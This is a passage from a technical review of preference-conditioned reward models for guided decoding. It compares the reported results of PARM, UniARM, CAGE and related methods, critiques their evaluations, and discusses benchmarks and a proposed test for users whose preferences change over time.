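HV has the same weakness with respect to the reference point. A method whose only result is (1.9, 2) has an HV of 3.8 from (0, 0), slightly less than the 4 of the method in the table. From (0.5, 0.5), its HV is 2.1, more than the 1.75 of the method in the table. The more distant the reference point, the more HV favours results that are extreme on one objective.

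Lee and colleagues give a rule for setting the reference point in their tests of MAESTRO. For each objective, they take the lowest reward that any method obtained at any preference vector and subtract a tenth of the range. Other researchers can reproduce this point only with the same set of methods, since adding one very poor method would lower it and change every method's HV. The papers on PARM, UniARM and CAGE define HV with a reference point z but do not give its value.

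### Results on the safety task

All three papers use Alpaca-7B as the base model and reward models of the same size. Each result below is HV followed by MIP. Rewarded Soups and MOD train the language model itself.

| | PARM's paper | UniARM's paper | CAGE's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Helpfulness weights | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 1,024 | 512 | 512 |
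| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 / 1.40 | 68.54 / 1.61 | – |
| MOD | 89.96 / 2.15 | 88.73 / 2.36 | 114.05 / 0.513 |
| GenARM | 99.34 / 0.80 | 97.68 / 1.78 | 110.66 / 0.506 |
| PARM | **113.38 / 2.59** | 108.95 / 2.75 | 102.64 / 0.502 |
| UniARM | – | **129.16 / 3.58** | – |
| CAGE | – | – | **261.26 / 0.795** |
| CAGE+ | – | – | 176.60 / 0.667 |

Each paper reports the best scores for its own method. The first two papers rank the older methods in the same order by HV, which is some evidence that PARM improves on GenARM. Their MIP scores are less consistent. GenARM's MIP is 0.98 higher in UniARM's paper than in PARM's, although both papers describe the same base model, training settings and grid of vectors. This difference is larger than UniARM's 0.83 lead over PARM. The shorter maximum length may explain some of it, since it can cut off or alter the text that the reward models score.

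Chen and colleagues report that CAGE achieves gains of more than 200% in HV and more than 150% in MIP. Those figures match CAGE's scores as percentages of the best older method's scores. The actual increases are 129% in HV and 55% in MIP.

### A larger base model

The same 7B reward models can guide Alpaca-65B. For this test, Lin and colleagues used a version of MOD that trains small models and uses them to steer the large one.

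| Method | PARM's paper | UniARM's paper | CAGE's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD with small models | 96.57 / 2.94 | – | – |
| GenARM | 114.76 / 1.81 | 111.72 / 1.99 | 262.23 / 0.722 |
| PARM | **121.73 / 3.46** | 120.85 / 3.52 | 221.96 / 0.657 |
| UniARM | – | **131.81 / 3.76** | – |
| CAGE | – | – | **356.32 / 0.828** |

The winners are unchanged, which supports the claim that a small reward model can steer a much larger base model. But UniARM gains little from the larger base model, and its lead over PARM shrinks from 20 to 11 in HV and from 0.83 to 0.24 in MIP. In PARM's paper, MOD has a lower HV than GenARM but a much higher MIP, so which of the two is better depends on the measure.

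### Three objectives

The next test adds humour, using prompts from HH-RLHF.

| | PARM's paper | UniARM's paper | CAGE's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Tulu-2-13B | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat |
| Reward model parameters | 1.1 billion | 7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Preference vectors | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Test prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| MOD with small models | 42.92 / 0.92 | – | – |
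| GenARM | 44.38 / 0.93 | 97.37 / 1.07 | 7.17 / 0.684 |
| PARM | **82.12 / 1.42** | 119.16 / 1.21 | – |
| UniARM | – | **125.62 / 1.34** | – |
| CAGE | – | – | **7.26 / 0.723** |

PARM's HV is 85% higher than GenARM's in the PARM paper and 22% higher in the UniARM paper. The two evaluations differ in models, guidance strength (β was 1 in the PARM paper and 0.1 in the UniARM paper) and maximum length (2,048 tokens and 128 tokens, respectively). For the UniARM paper, Xie and colleagues also trained PARM and UniARM for three epochs but GenARM's reward models for only one.

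Of the 36 vectors in the PARM and UniARM tests, 30 give at least one objective no weight, so the scores mostly reflect trade-offs between two objectives at a time. Chen and colleagues used 31 vectors, 13 of which weight all three objectives, and also reported results for each pair. CAGE's overall HV was only 1% higher than GenARM's, but the difference varied by pair. CAGE did much better when helpfulness competed with humour, with an HV of 2.26 against GenARM's 1.60 and an MIP of 0.865 against 0.678. It did worse when harmlessness competed with humour, with an MIP of 0.810 against 0.907.

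### Which parts of PARM and UniARM help

Both groups also tested reduced versions of their method on the safety task with Alpaca-7B. In UniARM's paper, "overall loss" means the extra training term based on which response wins under the full preference vector.

| Version | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| **PARM's paper** | | |
| Diagonal matrices, as in Panacea | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| Preference-dependent term only | 104.42 | 2.38 |
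| Shared and preference-dependent terms (PARM) | 113.38 | 2.59 |
| **UniARM's paper** | | |
| PARM's adapter | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| Scaling and shifting only, no overall loss | 99.52 | 2.20 |
| Shared adapter with scaling and shifting, no overall loss | 123.53 | 3.23 |
| The same with the overall loss (UniARM) | 129.16 | 3.58 |

In PARM, replacing diagonal matrices with a full one mainly improves mean inner product (MIP), while adding the shared term mainly improves hypervolume (HV).

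UniARM's scaling and shifting do better than PARM's adapter when they have shared features to act on, and worse when they don't. Adding the overall loss contributes about 28% of UniARM's total HV gain over PARM and 42% of its MIP gain. Xie and colleagues did not report results for PARM's adapter with this loss, so PARM might gain some of UniARM's advantage through a change in training alone.

### Generation time

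A single reward model saves more time when the reward models are large compared with the base model. In the PARM paper's three-objective test, GenARM took 48.39 seconds to generate 512 tokens and PARM took 38.96, a saving of 19%. In the UniARM paper, GenARM took 18.61 seconds for 128 tokens, while PARM and UniARM each took 8.69, a saving of 53%.

The number of parameters explains most of this. A 7B base model with three 1.1B reward models has 10.3 billion parameters in total, compared with 8.1 billion with one reward model. For a 13B base model with 7B reward models, the totals are 34 billion with three reward models and 20 billion with one.

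Slow generation also limits how thoroughly researchers can test a method. Chen and colleagues measured 67 seconds per prompt for CAGE. At that speed, running the full test of 1,500 prompts with each of the eleven vectors would take about 307 hours on one A100 GPU.

### Why GenARM and PARM change places

PARM beats GenARM in the PARM and UniARM papers, but GenARM beats PARM in the CAGE paper. GenARM's lead there is only 0.004 in MIP with Alpaca-7B, effectively a tie, but 40 in HV and 0.065 in MIP with Alpaca-65B. Chen and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

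The shorter maximum length is an unlikely cause, because UniARM's paper used the same limit and PARM still won. The range of preference vectors is a more likely cause. The plotted results in CAGE's paper leave out helpfulness weights of 0, 0.9 and 1, but Chen and colleagues trained PARM on vectors from a Dirichlet distribution with c = 0.5, which favours extremes. About 41% of those training vectors put more than 0.9 of the weight on one objective, and the plotted results include no such vectors.

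Their versions of the older methods also used different adapter ranks. GenARM's was 4 instead of 8, which would more likely hurt GenARM than help it. MOD's was 64 instead of 8, which may be why MOD rose from below both methods in HV to above them. Without a test that changes one setting at a time, the cause of the reversal remains uncertain.

The scores also use different scales. In the three-objective test, the PARM and CAGE papers both used a 1.1B TinyLLaMA reward model to guide LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, yet GenARM's HV was 44.38 in one and 7.17 in the other. On the safety task, every MIP in the CAGE paper is between 0.50 and 0.83, which suggests that Chen and colleagues rescaled the rewards before calculating MIP, although they do not say so. CAGE's HV of 261 on the safety task, compared with 129 for UniARM, therefore does not show that CAGE is twice as good.

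### Where CAGE's lead might come from

CAGE would have an unfair advantage if it used the test's two reward models during generation. The main text of CAGE's paper implies that it did, since it says these models provide both the "initial reward assignment" and the final evaluation. But in the appendix, the token scores come from the reward models trained for GenARM, and the cost table lists CAGE as reusing them. The appendix's account is more plausible, because CAGE needs a probability for each candidate token and the test's reward models give only one score per response. If that account is correct, CAGE had the same information as GenARM, and CAGE+ had the same information as PARM.

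Xie and colleagues describe labelling UniARM's training pairs with the same kind of open-source reward models that later grade the responses. If they trained PARM on the dataset's original labels, UniARM had an advantage over PARM unrelated to its architecture.

Stronger guidance may also have helped CAGE's results. Chen and colleagues ran GenARM with the equivalent of β = 1 and CAGE with β = 0.1, where a smaller β means stronger guidance. Suppose the base model considers two tokens equally likely and the only active objective scores one of them 0.5 higher. GenARM gives that token a probability of 0.62, and CAGE gives it 0.75, even though CAGE's incentives stay below their limits. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered CAGE's HV from 271 to 219, so a fair comparison would also tune β for GenARM and PARM.

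The choice of preference vectors probably also affects the results. When Chen and colleagues tested different settings, they used vectors in steps of 0.2, including both extremes. CAGE+ had an HV of 233 to 275 in all six of those tests, compared with 177 in the main test. CAGE reached 329 with 20 candidate tokens and 328 with 100, but only 261 in the main test, which used 50. It would be strange for 50 candidates to do much worse than both 20 and 100, so the different vectors are the likelier explanation. For CAGE+, the difference in HV is about as large as its lead over PARM.

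### Tests on newer base models

The base models in these tests, Alpaca, Llama 2 and Tulu 2, all date from 2023. Lee and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still used Llama 2 7B. Tests of related methods have used newer models. Kim and colleagues ran GenARM on models from 2024, but with written system prompts instead of numerical weights. Luo and colleagues tested MATO on Qwen3 models from 2025 and varied the weights, but MATO has no trained reward model.

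The base model determines how much steering can change the output. A harmlessness reward can make a large difference to Alpaca-7B, which answers many harmful requests, but it might change little in a current assistant, which already refuses most of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that CAGE's results on harmlessness and humour are weak because LLaMA-2-7B-Chat may already be so inclined towards harmlessness that their method has little to add. But better base models could also be easier to steer, because they can produce more good responses at each trade-off. Results from 2023 models cannot show which effect is larger.

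### What a fuller report would include

A direct test of control is whether raising an objective's weight raises its reward. In Xie and colleagues' published replies to the prompt about a sexist stereotype, PARM's helpfulness and harmlessness scores each moved in the wrong direction at four of the ten steps between preference vectors. UniARM's helpfulness score moved in the wrong direction at two steps, and its harmlessness score at none.

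Yet PARM has the higher MIP on this prompt, 6.3 against 5.3 for UniARM. Harmlessness scores varied about three times as much as helpfulness scores, so PARM's MIP rose when it switched to safe replies while helpfulness still had most of the weight. MIP can therefore be higher for the method that responds less smoothly. Counting reversals for every prompt would show erratic behaviour that averages can hide.

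Researchers could also measure how far each response falls short of the requested trade-off. The weights set no exact target, so this measure compares the method's results with each other. For each preference vector, the shortfall is the highest weighted reward among all the method's results minus the weighted reward of the result it returned for that vector. In the earlier table, the shortfall is 0 for the correct assignment. After the swap, it is 1 for one vector and 2 for the other, an average of 1.5. Adding a constant to the rewards does not change the shortfall, but the objectives still need comparable scales. A method that always gives the same response would also have a shortfall of 0, so researchers need to report the range of rewards the method can produce as well.

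Lee and colleagues show why range is useful. They asked a model trained with MAESTRO on one pair of objectives to balance another pair, changing only the instructions in its prompt. Its results covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) adds a different check, in which GPT-4o judges whether the guided response or the base model's better suits the preference vector.

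Fluency should be measured separately because a reward model can give a high score to poor text. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the preference vector puts all the weight on humour in a conversation about music classes for babies. CAGE's reply includes "90s, 80s, whatever. 20s? You got lucky there!" and scores about 1.0 for humour. GenARM's joke about not being a music expert is more intelligible but gets about the same score. Lee and colleagues, who used the same humour classifier, note that it rewards brief, casual replies. A judge that rated coherence and relevance at each preference vector would show whether steering had damaged the text.

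Training and testing each method several times would show which differences are reliable. Over the five runs by Lee and colleagues, MAESTRO's HV on harmlessness and helpfulness averaged 10.59 with a standard deviation of 0.22, clearly above the 9.48 of its closest competitor, Bone Soups, a variant of Rewarded Soups. On summarisation, MAESTRO scored 1.478 and Bone Soups 1.470, with standard deviations of 0.111 and 0.026, so a single run could easily have put either method ahead. In the same summarisation test, Panacea had the highest MIP but the lowest HV of the five methods, and its worst result at any preference vector was lower than that of any other method. The main results for PARM, UniARM and CAGE include no measure of variation. Large differences, such as PARM's lead over GenARM with three objectives, may well hold up in repeated runs, but UniARM's 5% lead over PARM in HV on that task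 is harder to trust.

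## Tests with real users' texts and with preferences that change

The tests of PARM, UniARM and CAGE supplied the preference vector and used reward models to score the output. Software has to infer a real person's preferences, and that person may not like an output that earns a high reward. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined both problems in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They took methods that learn a user vector from past choices, including LoRe, PReF and VPL, and used the resulting reward models in ARGS to guide frozen base models of up to seven billion parameters. Each method learned from one group of users and then adapted to new ones.

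| Dataset | What users chose between | Training users | New users | Average choices per new user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Summaries of Reddit posts | 10 | 31 | 100 |
| PRISM | Chatbot replies | 1,232 | 139 | 14.5 |
| Pref-LaMP | Titles of research papers | 485 | 126 | 49.2 |

### Ranking responses alone and under guidance

Papers on user vectors usually report how often the reward model ranks a held-out pair of responses correctly. Decoding combines the reward with the base model's probabilities, so Rezk and colleagues also measured how often the combined score favours the response the user chose.

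Suppose the base model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −36, and the reward model scores them 3 and 1. The reward model ranks the pair correctly, but with a guidance strength of 1 the combined scores are −37 and −35, so guided decoding still favours the rejected response. With a strength of 3 the combined scores are −31 and −33, so it favours the chosen one.

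The table shows both kinds of accuracy on TLDR, where each user has one of two stylistic preferences. The last three columns give the accuracy of the combined score with base models of different sizes.

| Method | Reward model alone | 135M | 360M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | **82.6%** | **81.1%** | **81.1%** | **81.0%** |
| A separate small network per user | 76.8% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 55.1% |
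| Reward shared by all users | 73.7% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| GenARM, shared by all users | 53.7% | 53.1% | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| Base model alone | – | 62.0% | 61.6% | 64.6% |

LoRe is the best evidence here for guidance with a user vector. It kept almost all of its accuracy when combined with the base model and beat the base model alone by 16 to 20 points.

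The other methods mostly did no better than the base model, and more accurate reward models did not always guide it better. Rezk and colleagues measured the agreement between reward-model accuracy and guidance performance with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the methods in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.31 with the smallest base model and 0.08 and 0.09 with the larger two. If LoRe is left out, the relationship reverses. Among the other five reward models in the table, the more accurate model in a pair led to lower combined accuracy in seven of the ten pairs at 1.7B.

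Some of the gap between the base model and the guided versions may come from response length. The base model's score is its average log-probability per token, but the combined score is a sum over tokens, which penalizes longer responses.

On PRISM, the reward model shared by all users ranked responses better than every personalised one. On the full test set it was correct 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for PReF and 56.5% for LoRe. Bose and colleagues had reported that LoRe ranked responses better than a shared reward. Rezk and colleagues attribute such conflicts to released code that does not reproduce published results, missing comparisons with shared rewards, and different choices of datasets. When the rewards guided decoding, VPL (64% to 66%) and the shared reward (65%) performed about equally. That test used only one pair per new user because of its cost, so differences of several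 points could be due to chance.

### Comparing output with what people wrote

A system that ranks two existing responses correctly may still write poor ones, so Pref-LaMP tests the writing directly. It contains researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. The system reads an abstract and writes a title, which Rezk and colleagues compare with the researcher's own.

Their main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If a system writes "Learning to summarise long documents" and the author wrote "Summarising long documents with graphs", the titles share two of their five words and the score is 40. The measure needs no reward model or AI judge, but a good title in entirely different words scores 0.

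The simplest alternative to a learned reward is in-context learning. The software puts eight of the user's past choices into the prompt, either picked at random or retrieved as the most similar to the new request. The table shows ROUGE-1 for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| GenARM | 40.8 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
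| Shared reward | **41.4** | **45.5** | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | **41.4** | **45.5** | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Random examples in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | **46.8** | **48.9** |

With the two smaller models, reward guidance did slightly better than putting retrieved examples in the prompt. From 3B upwards, examples did better, and their lead grew with model size. At 7B, examples gained 3.4 points over no adaptation, while the best reward-guided method gained 0.5. Larger models also kept improving as the prompt included more examples.

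LoRe and the shared reward produced almost identical scores at every size, so LoRe's personal weights made no visible difference to the titles, even though the two reward models had ranking accuracies of 66% and 85%. Another shared reward model, which averages its scores over all tokens, ranked 78% of title pairs correctly when combined with the 7B base model, more than any other reward used with ARGS. However, the titles generated with it scored only 38.9, well below the score without adaptation.

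Part of this mismatch comes from how the pairs were built. The rejected title comes from another paper with a similar abstract, so a reward model can often reject it because it doesn't fit the paper, without learning anything about the author. High accuracy on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model has captured personal style.

For ten-word titles, the three-point ROUGE-1 advantage of examples amounts to about one additional shared word in every three titles. Researchers often write several papers on one subject, so retrieved titles may supply technical terms as well as style. Titles also leave little room for the trade-offs between objectives that PARM and UniARM target.

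The study also did not test every kind of reward model. LoRe and the other personalised methods were trained on finished responses, but ARGS applied them to unfinished text. GenARM is trained for token-level guidance, but the study used the same version for all users. It did not test a preference-conditioned autoregressive model like PARM. Rezk and colleagues suspect that the problem is more fundamental than scoring unfinished text, since GenARM did no better than the others. Still, their results suggest that any new method should be compared with in-context learning, at least with base models of 3B parameters or more.

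Rewards did better in *PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on product reviews by real users. The method runs a language model over a user's old reviews and records, at each token, the model's probabilities for 41 style words such as "formal", "concise" and "vivid". The averages form a profile of the user. The base model then writes ten candidate reviews, and the method keeps the one whose profile is closest to the user's. The table shows ROUGE-1 on the same scale as before.

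| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2B, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 31.4 | 26.0 |
| Retrieved reviews in the prompt | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Amplifying the effect of the user's context | 25.4 | 28.7 |
| PrefReward | **31.6** | **33.9** |

PrefReward beat retrieval with both models, but by only 1.1 to 1.4 points, and with Llama 2 it was 0.2 points ahead of no personalisation. It also generated ten reviews for each one it returned. Amplifying the context, an approach similar to OPAD, did worse than retrieval with both models. In both studies, small or older models made poor use of examples in a prompt. Neither study tested a current large model. The trend in Pref-LaMP suggests that examples would do better still with one.

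### Letting a reward model judge its own guidance

Many earlier papers on guided decoding reported large gains because they used the same reward model to guide the text and to grade it. To show the effect, Rezk and colleagues repeated this kind of evaluation on Pref-LaMP. Each reward model compared a title written under its own guidance with one from the unguided 7B model.

| Reward model | Prefers its own guided title | Change in ROUGE-1 |
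|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 99.8% | −0.3 |
| Shared reward | 99.9% | +0.5 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 96.3% | −4.4 |
| LoRe | 73.7% | +0.5 |
| VPL | 48.4% | −7.9 |

With all four base models, GenARM's reward model almost always gave higher scores to the titles it had guided, although these were no closer to the authors' own titles. The scores were higher because decoding favours tokens that the reward model scores highly, and the evaluation adds up those same scores.

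Suppose ten responses are equally good, but the reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the highest-scoring response raises the measured reward by about 1.5 on average, even though that response is no better than the others. The same reward model would also score it above a new, equally good response 91% of the time. Guided decoding makes such a selection at every token, so small errors can accumulate over a whole response.

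Using a different reward model as the judge reduces the problem, but the two models may share errors if they learned from similar labels, as may have happened in UniARM's tests. AI judges have their own biases, and word-overlap scores miss good paraphrases, so agreement between measures with different weaknesses would be the most convincing evidence.

### Life events that change a preference

Pref-LaMP treats an author's style as fixed. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to test whether language models can detect changes in preferences. The version from November 2026 has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. For each user, a generator sets preferences and life events, then produces a matching six-month conversation history, which averages about 163,000 tokens. When an event changes a user's preferences, the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, although later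 conversations may reveal them.

In each question, the model chooses which of five replies suits the user now. In one, a restaurant owner is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. She used to find stories comforting, but after several life events she prefers step-by-step plans. The options are a story, a three-step plan and three replies in other styles, and all five suit the situation. A model that chooses the story has retained her old preference without updating it.

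Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five language models had all answered incorrectly without seeing the history. This removed questions whose correct answer was obviously attractive, so the percentages don't measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use.

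Models averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. Every model showed both patterns, but both are small on average. Models also favored the old preference mostly on questions written by o3, one of the three language models that wrote the data. They chose it in 38.2% of their errors on those questions, but in 25.7% and 24.6% on the other two sets. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in identifying preferences from a long history, whether or not they have changed.

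A test of two newer models gives stronger evidence that models have trouble with changed preferences in particular. It used 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what the models could read.

| Input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | **49.0%** | **69.0%** |
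| The model's own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. Rewording that sentence to avoid naming the new preference gave similar results, which suggests that the models did more than match words. Even with the change stated, they answered many questions incorrectly.

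Some of those errors may reflect debatable answers, because a life event usually makes the new preference plausible but not certain. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the life event. At least two of the three chose the intended new preference on 86.7% of the questions, and all three did on 70%.

Retrieval was the strongest method on Pref-LaMP, but it lowered accuracy here. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when ten turns selected by keyword search replaced the full history. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A question about how to calm someone before a debate shares few words with a conversation about a fire or an award. Similar past examples are useful while a preference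 lasts, but they can reintroduce the old preference after it changes.

The generator's rate of change, 15% of life events, is based on the survey described earlier. That survey's estimate of 17.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9% and depends strongly on how far ratings must move to count as a change. The threshold was three points; a threshold of two would give 45.7%, and four would give 6.6%. The estimate also includes ordinary fluctuation, since people rarely rate the same thing identically two weeks apart. The sample was also narrow, with 159 of the 160 participants aged 18 to 39 and 87% working in data annotation or AI training.

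### Preferences that change between tasks

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from those behind CAGE and PAD, tests agents that act for a user as well as talk to them. The agents order deliveries, book travel and arrange visits to shops and restaurants for 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences. Preferences can appear, disappear or change between tasks, and the agent has to infer these changes from conversations and from records of browsing, orders and reviews, many of which are irrelevant.

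With the full history available, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of tasks on average and succeeded in all four attempts on 33.7%. Its average fell to 45.4% when it had to rely on its own stored notes and to 43.0% with retrieval. Success also declined over a user's sequence of tasks, but the history grew longer too, so this decline does not isolate the effect of changing preferences. The main results combine tasks affected by a preference change with other tasks.

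In a more revealing test, Chen and colleagues gave the agents the user's true preferences. Success rose only to 52.7% for DeepSeek models and 51.2% for Claude models, and most other families stayed below 50%. Acting on a preference is therefore a separate difficulty from knowing it. For a numerical system, the corresponding steps are inferring the right vector and producing text that follows it.

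### Guiding with an outdated vector

A preference-conditioned reward model steers text towards a given preference vector but does not keep that vector up to date. If the vector is outdated, the model will steer the text towards what the user used to want, and the better it steers, the less the text may match what the user wants now.

In the earlier hunting example, suppose a user once cared only about helpfulness but now gives it a weight of 0.3 and harmlessness a weight of 0.7. The next table shows three systems' scores under the new weights.

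| System | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the new vector | Refusal | 1 | 10 | **7.3** |
| Ignores the vector | List with advice | 8 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Follows the old vector | Plain list | 9 | 3 | 4.8 |

A system that never adapts does better here than one that perfectly follows an outdated preference vector. Tests with a fixed vector cannot detect this loss because they give the system the correct vector.

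HorizonBench does not measure the loss either. The models it tests read conversations and choose among replies, while a vector-based system would probably learn from comparisons or ratings. A small model trained to infer a few weights might outperform a general assistant at that narrower task. But right after a life event it would have just as little evidence, because the user would not yet have rejected any response in the old style.

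### Measuring adaptation over time

A test could join the two steps by changing a simulated user's preference vector partway through a series of requests, without telling the system. At each request, the system would generate one response with its inferred vector and another with the true one. The loss at request t is

L_t = α_t · q(α_t) − α_t · q(α̂_t)

where α_t is the user's true vector, α̂_t is the system's estimate, and q(α) lists the average rewards that the system obtains when it receives α. Both terms use the same decoder, so the difference isolates the cost of a wrong estimate. Four measures follow:

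- **Delay** is the number of requests after the change until the loss falls below a set level and stays there.
- **Loss during the delay** is the sum of L_t over those requests.
- **False updates** are large movements in the estimate when the user's lasting preferences have not changed, and L_t gives their cost.
- **Retention** measures whether the system preserves what it had learned about preferences that did not change.

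Retention needs care because the weights sum to one. Suppose the weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour move from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The first two weights have halved, but their ratio has not changed. A system that estimates (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) has the right weight for humour but has not kept the equal ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness.

Delay and false updates trade off against each other, so reporting only one can be misleading. The table compares two invented systems.

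| | Fast updating | Slow updating |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 4 requests | 14 requests |
| Loss during the delay | 6 | 20 |
| Loss per request when nothing has changed | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Fast updating saves 14 points each time preferences change but loses an additional 0.2 points on each request when they stay the same. It is therefore worthwhile only if preferences change more often than about once in 70 requests.

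In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) measured this tension with a smart-home assistant. They wrote 30 sequences of eight requests in which a user kept a preference, departed from it briefly or changed it for good. AdaHome predicts the user's choice from similar past requests and halves the weight of each one after about a week. The comparison system retrieves past choices and adds them to the prompt.

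| Measure | Retrieval | AdaHome |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a stable preference | 52.5% | **87.5%** |
| Returned to the old preference after a brief departure | 10% | **80%** |
| Adopted a lasting change | 30% | **100%** |
| Average delay | **2.0 requests** | 2.6 requests |

When retrieval adapted at all, it was slightly faster, but it usually treated a brief departure as a lasting change. The sample is small and the preferences concern whether devices are on or off, so the percentages will not apply to written style, though the set of measures would.

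*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring loss in generated dialogue. A simulated student switches without warning between wanting direct explanations and wanting questions to work through. The tutor is a frozen Llama 3.1 8B with a separate low-rank adapter for each teaching style, and a small classifier selects the adapter after every reply. Students raised no objection in 76.7% of their replies, compared with 79.2% when the tutor knew about the switch in advance. Satisfaction recovered at the first turn where the tutor could have seen a reaction.

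That fast recovery depends on students who complain clearly. One, for example, tells the tutor to stop reciting facts and ask "a real question instead". The tutor also has only two styles to choose between, whereas a preference vector can take any value between its extremes. HorizonBench describes a harder situation, in which the user makes no clear complaint.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) focuses on retaining what has been learned about a user's other preferences when one changes. Its small reward model chooses among responses from 21 frozen language models and receives only the user's rating of the chosen response. Like PReF, it keeps a matrix of how much past feedback has revealed about each direction in feature space. When a rating is unexpectedly far from the prediction, PEARL restores uncertainty only in the direction of that response's features. If a user stops wanting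 brief answers, the system can therefore keep what it learned about their preference for accuracy.

The test used ratings from 1,500 PRISM users, with artificial changes to some users' preferences. With moderate change, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the response with the best predicted rating. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount all old feedback equally, and it lost almost no performance when preferences were stable. A reward model that never updated did worse than random choice (0.480 against 0.537), which supports the concern about outdated vectors.

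PEARL's error tracker gives the latest error a weight of 0.7, so it reacts within one interaction to a change in preferences, but also to a single odd rating. The step that restores uncertainty ran after about 40% of interactions, and some of those runs must have been false alarms. The overall scores include the harm from these false alarms but do not show it separately.

The study most similar to the proposed test uses an actual preference vector. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, summarise product reviews for a simulated user who has hidden weights on ten aspects of a product. The software selects review sentences that match its estimate of the weights, and a frozen language model rewrites them as a summary. The user's rating then updates each weight:

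new weight ∝ old weight · exp(η · f · z)

Here f is how far the rating is above or below the user's usual rating, z is the aspect's share of the selected sentences, and η is the learning rate. Suppose two aspects have equal weights, their shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the rating is 0.3 above the user's usual rating. With η = 1, the weights become 0.54 and 0.46.

When the user's main interest moved gradually from one aspect to another, the estimate lagged behind. A version that sometimes selected lower-scoring sentences recovered better than one that always took the best match, because always taking the best match kept producing evidence about the old interest and little about the new one. T-POP's uncertainty bonus also addresses this risk.

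The simulated ratings came from the same ten aspects that the software was learning, which made the task easier. With feedback from three other, more independent sources, updating improved ratings by only 0.002, 0.005 and 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. PREFER controls which sentences the language model receives, but not the probability of each token the model writes.

Other tests of changing preferences retrain the language model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions (2026)* reverses a simulated user's style preferences after 250 interactions, and the model learns the new style through further training on the user's replies. *SPRInG (2026)* replaces one author's texts with another's for two periods and then returns to the first author. Its scores stay close to those without the swap, but each score covers a whole period, so it doesn't measure how quickly the model adapted within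 that period.

No published study appears to have changed preferences without announcing it, inferred the new preference vector and used it to guide decoding with a preference-conditioned reward model. Existing methods could be combined to do this. PARM or UniARM could generate the text, and either PREFER's update rule or Bayesian updating that allows for change could supply the vector.

Such a test should include temporary changes. *PersonaMem-v3 (2026)* examined 1,554 records of people's sustained interest in a category. Interest was repeatedly renewed in 77% of them and faded in 13%. Others showed short bursts of interest, which could reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting interest. *EXACT (2026)* adds that one person can want different things on different topics, so a formal email followed by a casual joke may involve no change in preferences.

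The simulated user should not judge responses with the reward model that guides them, or the result will be circular. The baselines should include in-context learning with both recent and retrieved choices in the prompt. Comparison with a system that keeps its original vector would show whether updating helps.

A version with human participants could follow the design of the HorizonBench survey and also ask them to compare pairs of responses throughout. The survey recorded only about 82 events with large changes, so a study of that size could estimate an average delay but would provide little information about particular kinds of change.
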